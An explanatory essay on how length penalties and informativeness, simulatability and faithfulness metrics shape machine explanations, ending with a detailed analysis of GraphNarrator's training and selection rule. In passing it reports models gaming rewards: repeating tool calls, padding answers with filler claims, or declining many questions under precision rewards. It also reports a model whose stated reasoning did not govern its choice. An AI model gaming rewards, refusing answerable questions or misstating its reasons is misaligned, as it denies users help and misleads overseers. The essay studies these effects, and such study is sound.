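# Informative versus brief machine explanations: length penalties and what they do for human readers

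## What a machine explanation is and how it is judged

A machine explanation is text offered to a person as the reason for a model's output, or as a description of the model's internal state. A bank's software may attach one to a loan refusal, and a chatbot will write one when a user asks why it gave an answer. Researchers train language models to write them, often by rewarding explanations that contain a lot of information about the decision. This reward doesn't discourage length, so developers add a length penalty. A length penalty is any term in the training objective, or in the rule for choosing among candidate texts, that lowers the score of longer text.

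A length penalty can shorten text while barely lowering a machine-computed score, yet not help any reader, even though developers usually justify the penalty as a benefit to readers. Testing whether it helps them requires a careful definition of "help".

### One decision, three explanations

Take an invented case. A classifier, which is a program that sorts texts into categories, labels restaurant reviews positive or negative. It labels this 50-word review negative:

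> The pasta was excellent and our waiter could not have been kinder. But we waited ninety minutes for a table we had booked, the bathroom had no soap, and the bill included a bottle of wine that nobody ordered. When I pointed this out, the manager shrugged. We won't return.

A language model could explain the label in 10 words:

> Negative, because the reviewer says that they will not return.

It could use 40:

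> Negative. The reviewer praises the pasta and the waiter, but the complaints outweigh the praise: a ninety-minute wait for a booked table, a bathroom without soap, a charge for wine nobody ordered, and a dismissive manager.

Or it could use 150:

> The classifier labelled this review negative. The reviewer calls the pasta excellent and says that the waiter could not have been kinder, but the party waited ninety minutes for a table they had booked, the bathroom had no soap, and the bill included a bottle of wine that nobody had ordered. When the reviewer pointed out the billing mistake, the manager shrugged. The last sentence, in which the reviewer rules out a return visit, carried the most weight. Without that sentence, the classifier would have labelled the review positive, because it gives praise for food more weight than complaints about service.

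The length ratio is the length of the explanation divided by the length of the input, so here it is 0.2, 0.8 and 3.

All three texts are generated rationales, meaning a language model wrote them afresh. An extractive rationale consists of words or sentences selected from the input, such as the review's last three words, "We won't return", so its length ratio can never exceed 1. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) point out in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that selection fails when the reason is not in the input. In one of their examples, the task is to decide whether a picture caption about a laughing child on a swing, with a woman standing behind her, implies that a mother is playing with her daughter. The human-written reason is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother", which no highlighting of the caption could express.

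### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the developer deletes the last sentence of the review, runs the classifier again, and the label flips to positive. Then the complaints alone did not outweigh the praise, and the 40-word explanation is wrong about the classifier, even though most people would probably have given the same explanation. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation sounds to a reader, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what drove the model's output. The 40-word explanation is plausible but not faithful. The 10-word and 150-word texts both pass this test, so a reader could not judge faithfulness from length here.

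The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between the two terms, but usage varies. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that work on hallucination uses "faithfulness" for agreement between a model's output and the user's input. The 40-word explanation would do well by that standard, since every complaint in it appears in the review.

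In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model drove straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. The principle it had stated was plausible but did not govern its second choice.

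### Informativeness and the PMI formula

Informativeness is how much an explanation tells a reader about the decision or the evidence behind it. A common way to put a number on it is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the log of how much more probable one text becomes once another is known. For an explanation E and a label y:

PMI(E, y) = log₂ [ P(y | E) / P(y) ]

A language model supplies both probabilities. If it gives "negative" a probability of 0.5 without the explanation and 0.9 with the explanation in its prompt, the PMI is log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.85 bits. An explanation that leaves the probability at 0.5 scores 0, and one that lowers it to 0.25 scores −1.

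The same formula can measure how much an explanation reveals about the evidence behind a prediction. *GraphNarrator* (Pan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) explains the predictions of neural networks that run on linked documents. It hides the input words that mattered most to a prediction and measures how much better a language model can guess them when it has the explanation. If the probability of the hidden word "return" rises from 0.05 to 0.40, the explanation scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The label score in the restaurant example cannot exceed 1 bit, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but each additional hidden word can add to the evidence score. This is partly why informativeness scores tend to grow with length.

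A high label score can also be nearly worthless. Merely opening with the word "Negative" would collect most of that single bit. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, call a rationale vacuous if it only joins the question and the answer into one sentence: asked where mushrooms keep fresh, with "refrigerator" as the answer, it states that mushrooms keep fresh in the refrigerator. Their metric uses such a sentence, b, as the baseline and credits a rationale r only for what it adds:

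REV = log₂ P(y | r, b) − log₂ P(y | b)

A rationale scores 0.17 bits if it raises the label's probability to 0.9 from the 0.8 given by the vacuous sentence. On a set of commonsense questions, two older accuracy-based metrics gave vacuous rationales quite high scores, while REV gave them low scores by construction.

### Simulatability

Simulatability is how well a person or model can predict the explained model's output from the explanation. Researchers usually report it as a gain:

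simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Readers might see the restaurant review and its label, then predict the classifier's label for 100 altered reviews. If they get 70 right without an explanation and 78 with one, the gain is 8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest possible gain, which here is 30 points, giving 27%. Across 18 models, they measured gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the largest possible gain. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer.

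A longer explanation can improve simulatability. Only the longest restaurant explanation includes the fact that the classifier gives food more weight than service, which would help a reader predict the label of a review that praises the food but complains about a rude waiter. But that fact takes up only 12 of the 150 words.

When the reader has to predict the output being explained, the explanation may give it away. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, correct for this by separating explanations that leak the output, meaning that a simulator can guess it from the explanation without seeing the input, from those that don't. They compute the gain in each group and average the two. A gain of 2 points among the leaking explanations and 10 among the rest would give a score of 6. They estimate that human-written explanations leaked the output about 85% of the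 time in one dataset and 97% in another.

Most of these numbers come from models used in place of human readers. Mayne and colleagues, for example, used five language models as predictors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defends this substitution by citing a positive correlation between simulatability and people's judgements of usefulness. But when three of the researchers who developed the leakage-adjusted metric took the simulator's role on 600 examples, their scores correlated with the model's at only 0.29.

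Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a more basic problem, which is that language models acting as simulators can often predict a classifier without any explanation. Given only a task description and the category names, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour, the simulators predicted it with over 70% accuracy on several datasets, where always giving the correct category would have scored 50%. Adding explanations changed the predictions only a little. When the experimenters replaced the category names with generic labels, the best-scoring "explanation" just revealed which category each label stood for. A rise in automated simulatability is therefore weak evidence that a person would understand the model better.

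### Rewards and penalty terms

Any of these scores can serve as a reward. A language model writes several candidate explanations, a program scores each, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Pan and colleagues do this by keeping the best candidates and training the model further on them. A developer can also subtract a penalty term from the reward to discourage something the reward would otherwise permit. Hase and colleagues, for example, subtract a term that grows as the output becomes easier to guess from the explanation alone. A length penalty instead subtracts a term that grows with the explanation's length.

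### Grice's maxim of quantity

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) described the trade-off between being informative and being brief. He argued that people in conversation expect one another to follow certain maxims, two of which concern quantity. A speaker should make a contribution "as informative as is required", and no more informative than that. For example, if someone mending a car needs four screws, a helper should hand over four, rather than two or six.

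Grice had doubts about setting an upper limit on information. He thought that too much information might only waste time, and that a separate maxim of relevance might already rule it out. But he also noted that surplus information can raise side issues, and that listeners may assume there was some point in supplying it. The soap in the 150-word explanation carries this risk, because a reader may conclude that hygiene affects the classifier's output. Grice put "Be brief" in a separate category, manner, which concerns how a speaker says something. A length ratio penalizes irrelevant facts and wordy statements of relevant facts equally.

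Under his maxim, the right amount of information also depends on the purposes of the exchange. People read explanations of models for different purposes, and what "easier" means depends on the purpose.

### Four meanings of "easier"

Preference is what people choose or rate highly. *Explingo* (2024), which describes a system that turns numerical explanations into prose, grades shorter texts higher on the assumption that users will tend to prefer them, other things being equal. That may well be true, but it shows little about the texts' other qualities. Hase and colleagues found that crowdworkers' ratings of explanations did not track leakage-adjusted simulatability, and that the best predictor of the ratings was whether the explanation gave the answer away. People sometimes even prefer empty explanations. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues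 (2022) asked raters which text they would use to explain an answer to someone without the background knowledge. Given a carefully written explanation and a vacuous restatement, raters picked the restatement for 9% of the questions and rejected both texts for another 14%.

Speed is the time a reader needs. At 240 words a minute, the three restaurant explanations take about 2.5, 10 and 38 seconds to read. The time to a decision is more useful to measure, and the shortest explanation saves less of it if the reader has to go back to the review to see what else is in it.

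Comprehension here means being able to predict what the model will do, which a simulatability test with human readers measures. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% and their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With so few participants, the accuracy gain could easily be noise, and it was small compared with the rise in confidence. When language models did a similar task, the stronger judge gained about 15 points and the weaker one about 30. The comparison is loose, since the models judged more explanations and first had to decide whether an answer could be inferred at all. I would still not expect a gain measured on models to be nearly as large for people.

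Checking means spotting errors, which a reader can fail to do despite good comprehension. For example, if a glowing review ends "We won't return, because we are moving abroad", a reader who understands the classifier will predict the label "negative". To check the label, the reader must also see that it is wrong. The related term legibility means how accurately and quickly a reader can tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong, and warns that such explanations may leave users less able to detect the errors.

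## Why rewards for informativeness favour long text

Adding a relevant detail to an explanation raises its informativeness, and adding any other sentence does not, on average, lower it. Both results follow from the chain rule, an identity in information theory. Training a model to maximise informativeness therefore pushes it towards longer text, because the score does not penalise length.

### The chain rule

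Let T stand for the true reasons for a decision, such as the input words that mattered most to it, and let S₁ and S₂ be two sentences of an explanation. Mutual information, written I, is PMI averaged over all the cases that can arise. The information that the two sentences carry about T splits into two parts:

I(T; S₁, S₂) = I(T; S₁) + I(T; S₂ | S₁)

The last term is what S₂ adds for a reader who already knows S₁. In full, it is the average of

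log₂ [ P(T | S₁, S₂) / P(T | S₁) ]

This average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is never negative. Intuitively, a reader who knows how reliable S₂ is can always ignore it, so having it cannot leave them worse off on average.

Adding a sentence can still lower the score of a single explanation. Suppose a classifier gives half of its negative labels because the reviewer refuses to return and the other half because the reviewer complains. The added sentence names one of these reasons and is right 80% of the time. When it is right, the probability of the true reason rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the explanation gains log₂(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.68 bits. When it is wrong, the probability falls to 0.2, and the explanation loses 1.32 bits. The average gain is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits. Training adds up the scores of many explanations,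 so the gains outweigh the occasional losses.

The total reaches its maximum when an explanation reveals T completely, and adding more text after that doesn't lower the score. If T consists of words hidden from the input, an explanation can reach the maximum by copying the whole input, which gives a length ratio of 1. Pan and colleagues score explanations on hidden words and combine that score with a length penalty.

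*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) tests a setup in which one language model summarises a student's past answers and another predicts the student's next answers from the summary alone. Longer summaries brought the predictions closer to those made from the full record, but accuracy was typically within 2% of the full-record result anyway. Most of the useful information fitted into a short text, so extra length added little, but it still raised the score.

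### Repetition and imperfect scoring models

If S₂ only rewords S₁, then I(T; S₂ | S₁) is zero. Repetition earns nothing and costs nothing, so the reward tolerates it.

A reward can lead to a lot of repetition merely by not penalizing it. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a model learned to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools, and one version of the reward counted only how many of the required calls it made. The model made 18.33 calls per question when only 3.15 were necessary, and half of them were repeats. In 97% of cases, it reached its call limit without answering. A reward that also accounted for unnecessary calls reduced the number to about 3. Although tool calls differ from sentences, a reward for covering the evidence in an explanation also doesn't penalize repetition.

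Repetition may even increase the reward when the scoring model is imperfect. The chain rule assumes correct probabilities, but a language model only estimates them, and its estimates may rise when a statement is repeated. If a repeated sentence raises the estimated probability of a hidden word from 0.40 to 0.45, the explanation's score rises by 0.17 bits with no new information.

Chen and colleagues address this explicitly by measuring usable information, which is what a given family of models can extract from a text. Under this measure, extra text is guaranteed to be harmless on average only for the best model in the family, and only if the family includes models that can ignore the extra text. They train their scoring models on human-written rationales and then apply them to machine-written ones, where this guarantee doesn't hold. The student summaries show that extra text can also make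 real models' predictions worse. Predictions from the summary were often better than predictions from the full record, even though a summary contains no more information about a student than the record behind it, so the extra text must have made prediction harder.

### Recall-type and precision-type scores

The scores discussed so far resemble recall, the share of the relevant evidence that an explanation covers. Precision is the share of the explanation's claims that are sound. Longer text tends to raise recall and lower precision.

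Suppose the developer of the restaurant classifier deletes facts from the review one at a time and finds that four of them affect the output: the pasta, the wait, the wine charge and the refusal to return. The 10-word explanation mentions only the refusal to return, while the 150-word explanation mentions all four, along with the waiter, the soap and the manager's shrug, none of which affected the output.

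| | 10 words | 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of the four facts that the text mentions | 1/4 = 25% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Precision: share of the mentioned facts that mattered | 1/1 = 100% | 4/7 = 57% |
| F₁: recall and precision combined | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The long explanation wins on recall and the short one on precision. The last row is a case of the F-score, which combines precision P and recall R:

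F_β = (1 + β²) P R / (β² P + R)

A β above 1 weights recall more than precision, and a β below 1 does the reverse. The two explanations tie at β = 0.5, and the short one scores higher at any lower value. Choosing β is therefore partly a decision about length, even though length does not appear in the formula.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested both kinds of reward on answers to medical questions. Each question came with a checklist of points a good answer should contain. When they rewarded a small language model only for the weighted share of checklist points it covered, recall rose from 22.6% to 35.7%. But the average answer became almost four times as long, and precision fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. A stronger model judging the answers preferred the new ones to the original model's in only 3.1% of comparisons.

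They then rewarded the F₁ score, which combines precision and recall. To compute precision, a grading model counts a sentence only if it is both correct and necessary. Each checklist point has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, so three sentences making the same point get a third each. A sentence with too little credit counts as unnecessary, so repetition lowers precision. Under this reward, recall was 32.5%, precision rose to 53.2%, and the answers were less than half as long as under the recall reward. The judge now preferred them to the original model's in 68% of comparisons. A simpler remedy, adding "every part is needed" and "every claim is correct" to the checklist, shortened the answers by only 8%.

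Methods for grading explanations can also favour long text. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain four-character idioms. They warn that long explanations can inflate recall-based scores by covering more keywords. They instead measure the precision of an explanation's word overlap with a reference text and multiply it by a penalty. The penalty applies when the explanation is longer than the reference without a proportional gain in meaning.

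Rewards for precision have the opposite fault of favouring short answers, especially when they are all-or-nothing. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, every claim is right in 74% of answers with 6 claims but in only 49% of answers with 14. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model a full reward only if a reference text supported every claim in its answer. On questions about a supplied document, the share of answers without an unsupported claim rose from 35.0% to 82.3%, while the average number of claims fell from 14.2 to 6.2. The individual claims did improve, with the share supported rising from 85.2% to 95.4%, but the model also learned to make fewer of them, even though the reward included a small deduction for sparse answers. Basing that deduction on the number of claims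 made answers longer again, but accuracy was the lowest of the variants compared.

The safest answer under such a reward contains no claims. One model that Wang and colleagues trained declined to answer about 30% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), one training method for faithful answers led models to decline to answer between 44% and 76% of the questions in two test sets. Another method shortened some models' answers to between 56% and 89% of their original length.

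However, precision can reward padding if it measures only whether claims are true. An explanation with one true and one false claim scores 50%, and adding eight true but irrelevant facts raises the score to 90%. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) calls such additions filler claims and found them in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that answers at length. One reward it examined rose with the number of filler claims because its factuality term outweighed its relevance term.

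*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found a similar pattern. Rewarding factual precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points and increased the number of supported facts, but the trained model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Rewarding relevance as well kept most of the gain in precision and raised the win rate to 54.4%. When the reward put heavy weight on detail, the model made 88% more claims than the original and the win rate dropped to 45.7%. A precision-type score therefore reliably favours brevity only if it penalises irrelevant claims, as in the restaurant table.

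### Length effects in faithfulness scores

Length also affects faithfulness scores. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, gave an early demonstration using two common scores for extractive rationales. Comprehensiveness measures how far a classifier's confidence drops when the rationale is deleted from the input. Sufficiency measures how well that confidence holds up when the classifier sees only the rationale. Both scores rose as the rationale took in more of the input, unsurprisingly, since a rationale that contains the whole input is perfectly sufficient and deleting it leaves nothing.

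The higher scores did not mean better rationales. Zhao and Aletras also checked how often each score ranked a method's rationale above a random selection of words. The scores generally did so less often as rationales grew, because a long random selection also contains enough of the input to do well. In one reading-comprehension dataset, rationales covering 30% of the input scored better on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency than those covering 20%, although both scores were worse at telling the method's rationales from random ones at 30%. Averaged over several lengths, comprehensiveness ranked the method's rationale higher in only 39% of pairs, and sufficiency in 35%.

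A more recent experiment found the opposite effect of length because it used a precision-type score. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) studied systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The score, "faithfulness", is the share of an answer's claims that the documents support. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered each of 50 questions under three prompts, one asking for a short sentence, one neutral and one asking for detail. The documents stayed the same across prompts, and GPT-5.1 also scored the answers.

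| Prompt | Mean length (tokens) | Raw score | Score adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| Neutral | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Verbose | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

Concise answers had a raw score 0.179 higher than verbose ones. To adjust for length, Levy and colleagues fitted a line relating the score to the logarithm of answer length across all 150 answers, then compared how far each group's answers lay above or below it. After this adjustment, verbose answers scored 0.110 higher. They conclude that brevity fully explains the concise answers' advantage, since a short answer contains fewer claims to verify.

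That conclusion needs some care, because having fewer claims does not by itself raise the average share that are supported. If every claim has an 80% chance of support, answers with 2 claims and answers with 20 will both average 80%. The longer answers probably scored lower because their additional claims had weaker support, and readers do encounter those claims. The adjustment also relies heavily on differences between the prompts, since length had almost no correlation with the score among the concise answers or among the neutral ones. The raw figures therefore better describe what a reader receives, while the adjusted figures are a reason to be cautious about crediting the concise prompt with better use of the documents.

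Another comparison by Levy and colleagues, on a different set of questions, shows that longer answers do not always score lower. A prompt that told the model to cite a passage for every claim scored 0.774, against 0.613 for a prompt that demanded a single sentence. The answers with citations still led by 0.109 after adjustment for length. The prompt's instructions for using the extra words evidently matter as much as the number of words.

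### Explanations that leak the answer

An explanation can also score well with very little text, by giving away the answer. Leakage-adjusted simulatability and REV are two corrections for this.

Hase and colleagues give leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight in their average so that leakage does not dominate the score. They do not regard leakage as a flaw in itself, since most human explanations leak.

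To test for leaks, Hase and colleagues need a simulator that can work from the explanation alone, so they randomly withhold either the input or the explanation while training it. In one of their examples, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to. The explanation, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", leaks the answer "exhaustion".

Weighting the leaking and non-leaking groups equally gives each explanation in the smaller group more influence on the score. When 97% of explanations leak, as in one of their datasets, the other 3% determine half of the score, and each of them counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. The leak test is also imprecise, because a blind guess among three possible outputs is right a third of the time, so some explanations will count as leaking by chance.

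Chen and colleagues approach the problem through the chain rule. With B for the vacuous sentence that serves as REV's baseline, Y for the label and R for the rationale, they start from this equation:

I(Y; R | B) = I(Y; R, B) − I(Y; B)

This is the identity from the start of the section, with the vacuous sentence in place of S₁. REV estimates the left-hand side for one example at a time, so its value can be negative, which Chen and colleagues take to mean that the rationale does not support the label. The value can also be positive for a wrong label if the rationale offers new information supporting that label, so REV measures support for an answer rather than its correctness.

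The vacuous baseline sentence already contains the answer, so an ideal reader could nearly always recover the label from it, and a rationale could add little. REV gives useful scores only because its scoring models recover the label less reliably than an ideal reader would. Its scores depend on which models a researcher chooses, so REV is better suited to ranking rationales than to measuring the absolute amount of information in them.

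Neither correction limits length. Both give no credit for restating the answer, but they still give credit for another fact that helps predict the label, no matter how many words surround it.

### Length bias in preference data

Many developers reward text that people seem to like instead of measuring how informative it is. They collect preference data, in which raters choose between pairs of responses, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The reward model then scores new text while the language model is being trained. If raters favour long responses, the reward model can learn to give longer text higher scores.

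Raters' preference for longer responses may be small in the raw data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the responses raters chose averaged 956 characters and the ones they rejected averaged 940, a difference of under 2%. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data. During training, a model produces many responses to the same prompt, and if the longer ones score even slightly higher, each round moves it a little further towards writing longer responses.

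Attempts to train length bias out of reward models have had limited success. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between score and response length in reward models already trained against this bias, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A further correction did not reduce these correlations, and it raised the highest to 0.44. A correlation alone does not prove bias, since the longer response may be better.

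*BiasReducer* (2026) defines length bias as a preference for longer or shorter responses regardless of quality. It treats verbosity bias, a preference for needlessly detailed or repetitive responses, as a separate fault. It tests reward models on pairs in which one response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, yet the human rater preferred the shorter one. A reward model that simply favours longer responses will get these pairs wrong. The pairs also show that raters do not always choose the longer text.

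Removing the influence of length also causes errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment in which two methods weakened the link between reward and length, one of them by balancing response lengths in the training data. Both also made the reward model worse at predicting people's choices overall, and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer response.

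## GraphNarrator: penalising explanation length relative to input length

GraphNarrator, which explains predictions about linked documents, rewards an explanation for two kinds of information and penalises it for being long relative to its input. Pan and colleagues also trained a version without the penalty, which directly shows how much the penalty lowers machine-computed scores on one dataset. They also asked people to rate explanations, but those ratings don't isolate the effect of length.

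### The task

A graph neural network classifies a node, which is an item in a network, using the node's own features and those of the nodes linked to it. Here, every node carries text. Cora, the smallest of the three datasets, contains 2,708 computer science papers with 5,429 citation links, and the classifier assigns each paper to one of seven fields, such as reinforcement learning. DBLP is a much larger citation network with 30 categories. Book-History links history books that Amazon customers often bought or viewed together, and has 12 categories.

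The classifier first uses BERT, an older language model from Google, to turn each text into numbers. It then passes those numbers along the links twice, so a prediction can depend on papers two links away. In one example, the target paper comes with 12 neighbouring abstracts.

Earlier methods explain such a prediction by scoring the nodes or words that mattered most. With 13 abstracts, the reader gets hundreds of scored words and has to work out what they have in common. GraphNarrator instead generates a prose explanation of why the classifier chose the category.

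### From importance scores to a trained explainer

No one has a collection of correct explanations for a classifier's decisions, so Pan and colleagues have to produce their own training data. They start with an existing attribution method, which scores each word in the neighbourhood by how much it contributed to the prediction. The system doesn't require a particular attribution method, so it can explain classifiers of different designs.

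A program then converts the scored network into a document. The target paper comes first, each paper linked to it becomes a section, and the papers linked to those become subsections. The program drops any paper in which no word scores above a threshold. If a link connects two different branches, the program adds a sentence in one section that points to the other. Each remaining word is followed by its score in brackets, as in "belief(43.68)".

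GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads this document and writes candidate explanations. Its prompt already specifies a "concise, human-readable explanation", so the later penalty acts on a model that has been instructed to be brief. The prompt also contains a worked example whose structure the model must copy, with node numbers and indents for the whole network, which limits how short an explanation can be. One published explanation, of a paper on reinforcement learning, runs to about 180 words. A third of the text consists of the opening sentence, which only states the category, and the last 43 words, which repeat that the paper and its direct neighbours are about reinforcement learning. The explanation saves words elsewhere by covering eight of the more distant papers in one sentence.

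The explanation in the worked example also follows the importance scores rather loosely. It justifies classifying a paper under "Probabilistic Methods" by citing the words "probabilistic" and "inference". Yet in the target paper, "present" has the highest score, at 16.50, while "probabilistic" has only 2.59. In the most relevant neighbour, "belief" scores up to 43.68, but the explanation mentions "probabilistic inference" and "Bayesian networks" instead. A person would find these reasons plausible, but the scores give them little support. The scores themselves are also a problem, since it is hard to see what a reader would learn from knowing that "present" mattered.

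A second small model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, supplies the probabilities used to score each candidate. A selection rule picks 50 good candidates, and GPT-4o-mini trains on them for three passes. The improved model then writes a new batch and the cycle repeats, a process Pan and colleagues call expert iteration. Over the rounds, both information scores generally rose and the length ratio gradually fell.

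The last step is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's output. The good candidates from the earlier steps serve as training data for LLaMA 3.1 8B, an open-weight Meta model that becomes the finished explainer. It receives the texts, the links and the predicted category, but no importance scores.

That omission matters for faithfulness because if two classifiers put a paper in the same category for different reasons, the finished explainer receives the same input in both cases and cannot distinguish them. *From Nodes to Narratives* (Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) objects on these grounds to any explainer that is given only the input and the prediction. The objection applies only partly to GraphNarrator, because its training texts came from one classifier's importance scores and could teach the explainer that classifier's general patterns. However, the explainer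 would not detect a case where the classifier departed from them.

### The three measures

The first measure is the PMI between the explanation E and the hidden important words R, where G_M is the rest of the input:

f_S = log [ P(R | G_M, E) / P(R | G_M) ]

No natural line separates important words from unimportant ones, so Pan and colleagues average this over several cut-offs. They suggest, for example, sampling the cut-off evenly between 0 and 30% of the words. A word at the 5% mark is hidden at five sixths of the cut-offs and a word at the 25% mark at one sixth, so the first word counts about five times as often.

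The second measure is the PMI between the explanation and the predicted category ŷ:

f_F = log [ P(ŷ | E) / P(ŷ) ]

Pan and colleagues mask everything in the explanation that relates to the label before scoring it, so that naming the category does not raise the score.

The third measure is the length ratio, with G for the whole input:

f_B = |E| / |G|

Training aims to raise the first two measures and lower the third. Pan and colleagues justify the third by saying that rewarding informativeness "may result in generating long and redundant explanations", which "bring difficulty for humans understanding". The first claim agrees with the chain-rule argument, but the second is about human readers, and none of the three measures involves them.

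### The selection rule

A candidate enters the training set only if it is in the top half of the current batch on all three measures. Suppose the batch consists of six invented explanations of one 500-word input:

| Candidate | f_S | f_F | Words | Length ratio | In the top half on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.90 | 200 | 0.40 | f_S, f_F |
| B | 0.45 | 0.60 | 170 | 0.34 | f_S |
| C | 0.41 | 0.80 | 120 | 0.24 | all three |
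| D | 0.36 | 0.75 | 190 | 0.38 | f_F |
| E | 0.30 | 0.40 | 140 | 0.28 | length |
| F | 0.20 | 0.50 | 60 | 0.12 | length |

Only C is selected, although it does not come first on any measure. A scores highest on both measures of information but is also the longest, and under the rule a high information score cannot offset length. Pan and colleagues mention a weighted sum as another way to select candidates. With equal weights, A would score 0.52 + 0.90 − 0.40 = 1.02 and C would score 0.97, so A would be selected instead.

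If the three measures were unrelated, one candidate in eight would pass the top-half rule, so finding 50 that pass would take about 400 candidates. If more informative candidates also tend to be longer, fewer will pass, and those that do will be unusually informative for their length, which is what the designers want.

The rule also ignores how far a candidate is from the middle of the batch. Shortening C from 120 words to 70 would not change the result, because it has already passed. The pressure towards brevity continues from round to round only because each new batch has its own midpoint. If the model learns to write shorter explanations, a text that passed in the first round may fail in the third.

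### What dividing by the input length does

When all the candidates explain the same input, dividing their lengths by the input's length does not change their order. In the table above, every length is divided by 500, so ranking the candidates by word count or by ratio gives the same result.

The batch in GraphNarrator is different, because the rule compares each candidate with all the candidates generated in that round, and these explain many different inputs. If m is the median ratio in the batch, a candidate passes the length test when

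|E| ≤ m × |G|

So each explanation has a word allowance proportional to its input. With a median of 0.3, the explanation of a 200-word input may have 60 words and the explanation of a 1,000-word input may have 300. Take an invented batch with two candidates for each:

| Input length | Explanation length | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 90 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 230 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 290 | 0.29 |

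Ranking by ratio keeps both explanations of the large input, including the longest text in the batch, while ranking by raw length keeps both explanations of the small one. Ranking within each input keeps the 70-word and 230-word explanations with either measure.

The pooled ratio favours large inputs whenever explanations grow more slowly than the texts they explain. GraphNarrator's format makes this likely, since the opening sentence and closing summary take about 60 words however many papers there are. If an explanation needs those 60 words plus one word for every five in the input, a 200-word input gets a 100-word explanation, a ratio of 0.5, and a 1,000-word input gets a 260-word explanation, a ratio of 0.26. Both explanations are equally economical, but the first would probably fail the length test and the second would probably pass.

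Pan and colleagues did not measure this effect, which is an inference from the rule as they state it. It would be small if the inputs in a batch were of similar length, and it would be easy to check by comparing the inputs behind the 50 selected explanations with those in the whole batch. Training on selected texts generally makes such checks possible. GraphNarrator's training loop builds on a method called *RAFT*, and in the paper introducing it, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) describe a reward model that mistakenly favoured emoji. They noticed because the selected responses had become less diverse, and they filtered out the faulty ones before training.

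Dong and colleagues mainly rank responses within a prompt, picking the best of several, rather than across prompts. Their reward model learned from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and the prompt itself has a large effect on the reward, so they consider comparisons across prompts meaningless. They note that pooling responses from different prompts makes better use of the samples, and they allow it where the rewards are comparable.

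GraphNarrator's scores are only partly comparable in this sense. The prediction score f_F, for instance, cannot exceed −log P(ŷ). With base-2 logarithms, an explanation can score at most 3.32 bits if the scoring model gives the category a probability of 0.1 beforehand, but only 0.15 bits if it gives 0.9. If explanations of different predictions were ranked together, even a perfect explanation of the second prediction could fall in the bottom half.

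Dividing by the input length still makes sense, because an explanation that covers 12 neighbouring papers may need more words than one that covers two. Ranking all explanations together by raw length would fill the training set with explanations of papers that have few links. If the number of words needed were exactly proportional to the input length, the ratio would treat large and small inputs equally.

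Results from Baghershahi and colleagues suggest that the explanation length a reader needs grows more slowly than the input. Their system, GSPELL, selects the neighbouring nodes that support a classification. On Cora, it selected an average of 2.07 nodes from neighbourhoods of about 37, or 5.5%. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, it selected 12.8 from neighbourhoods of about 1,990, or 0.6%. These neighbourhood sizes are inferred from a random baseline that selects half the nodes in each neighbourhood. By ratio, the WikiCS explanations were nearly nine times as concise, but they gave a reader six times as many nodes to look at. The datasets differ, and nodes are not words, so the comparison is only suggestive. Baghershahi and colleagues report the number of nodes rather than the ratio, and the number is closer to the work a reader has to do.

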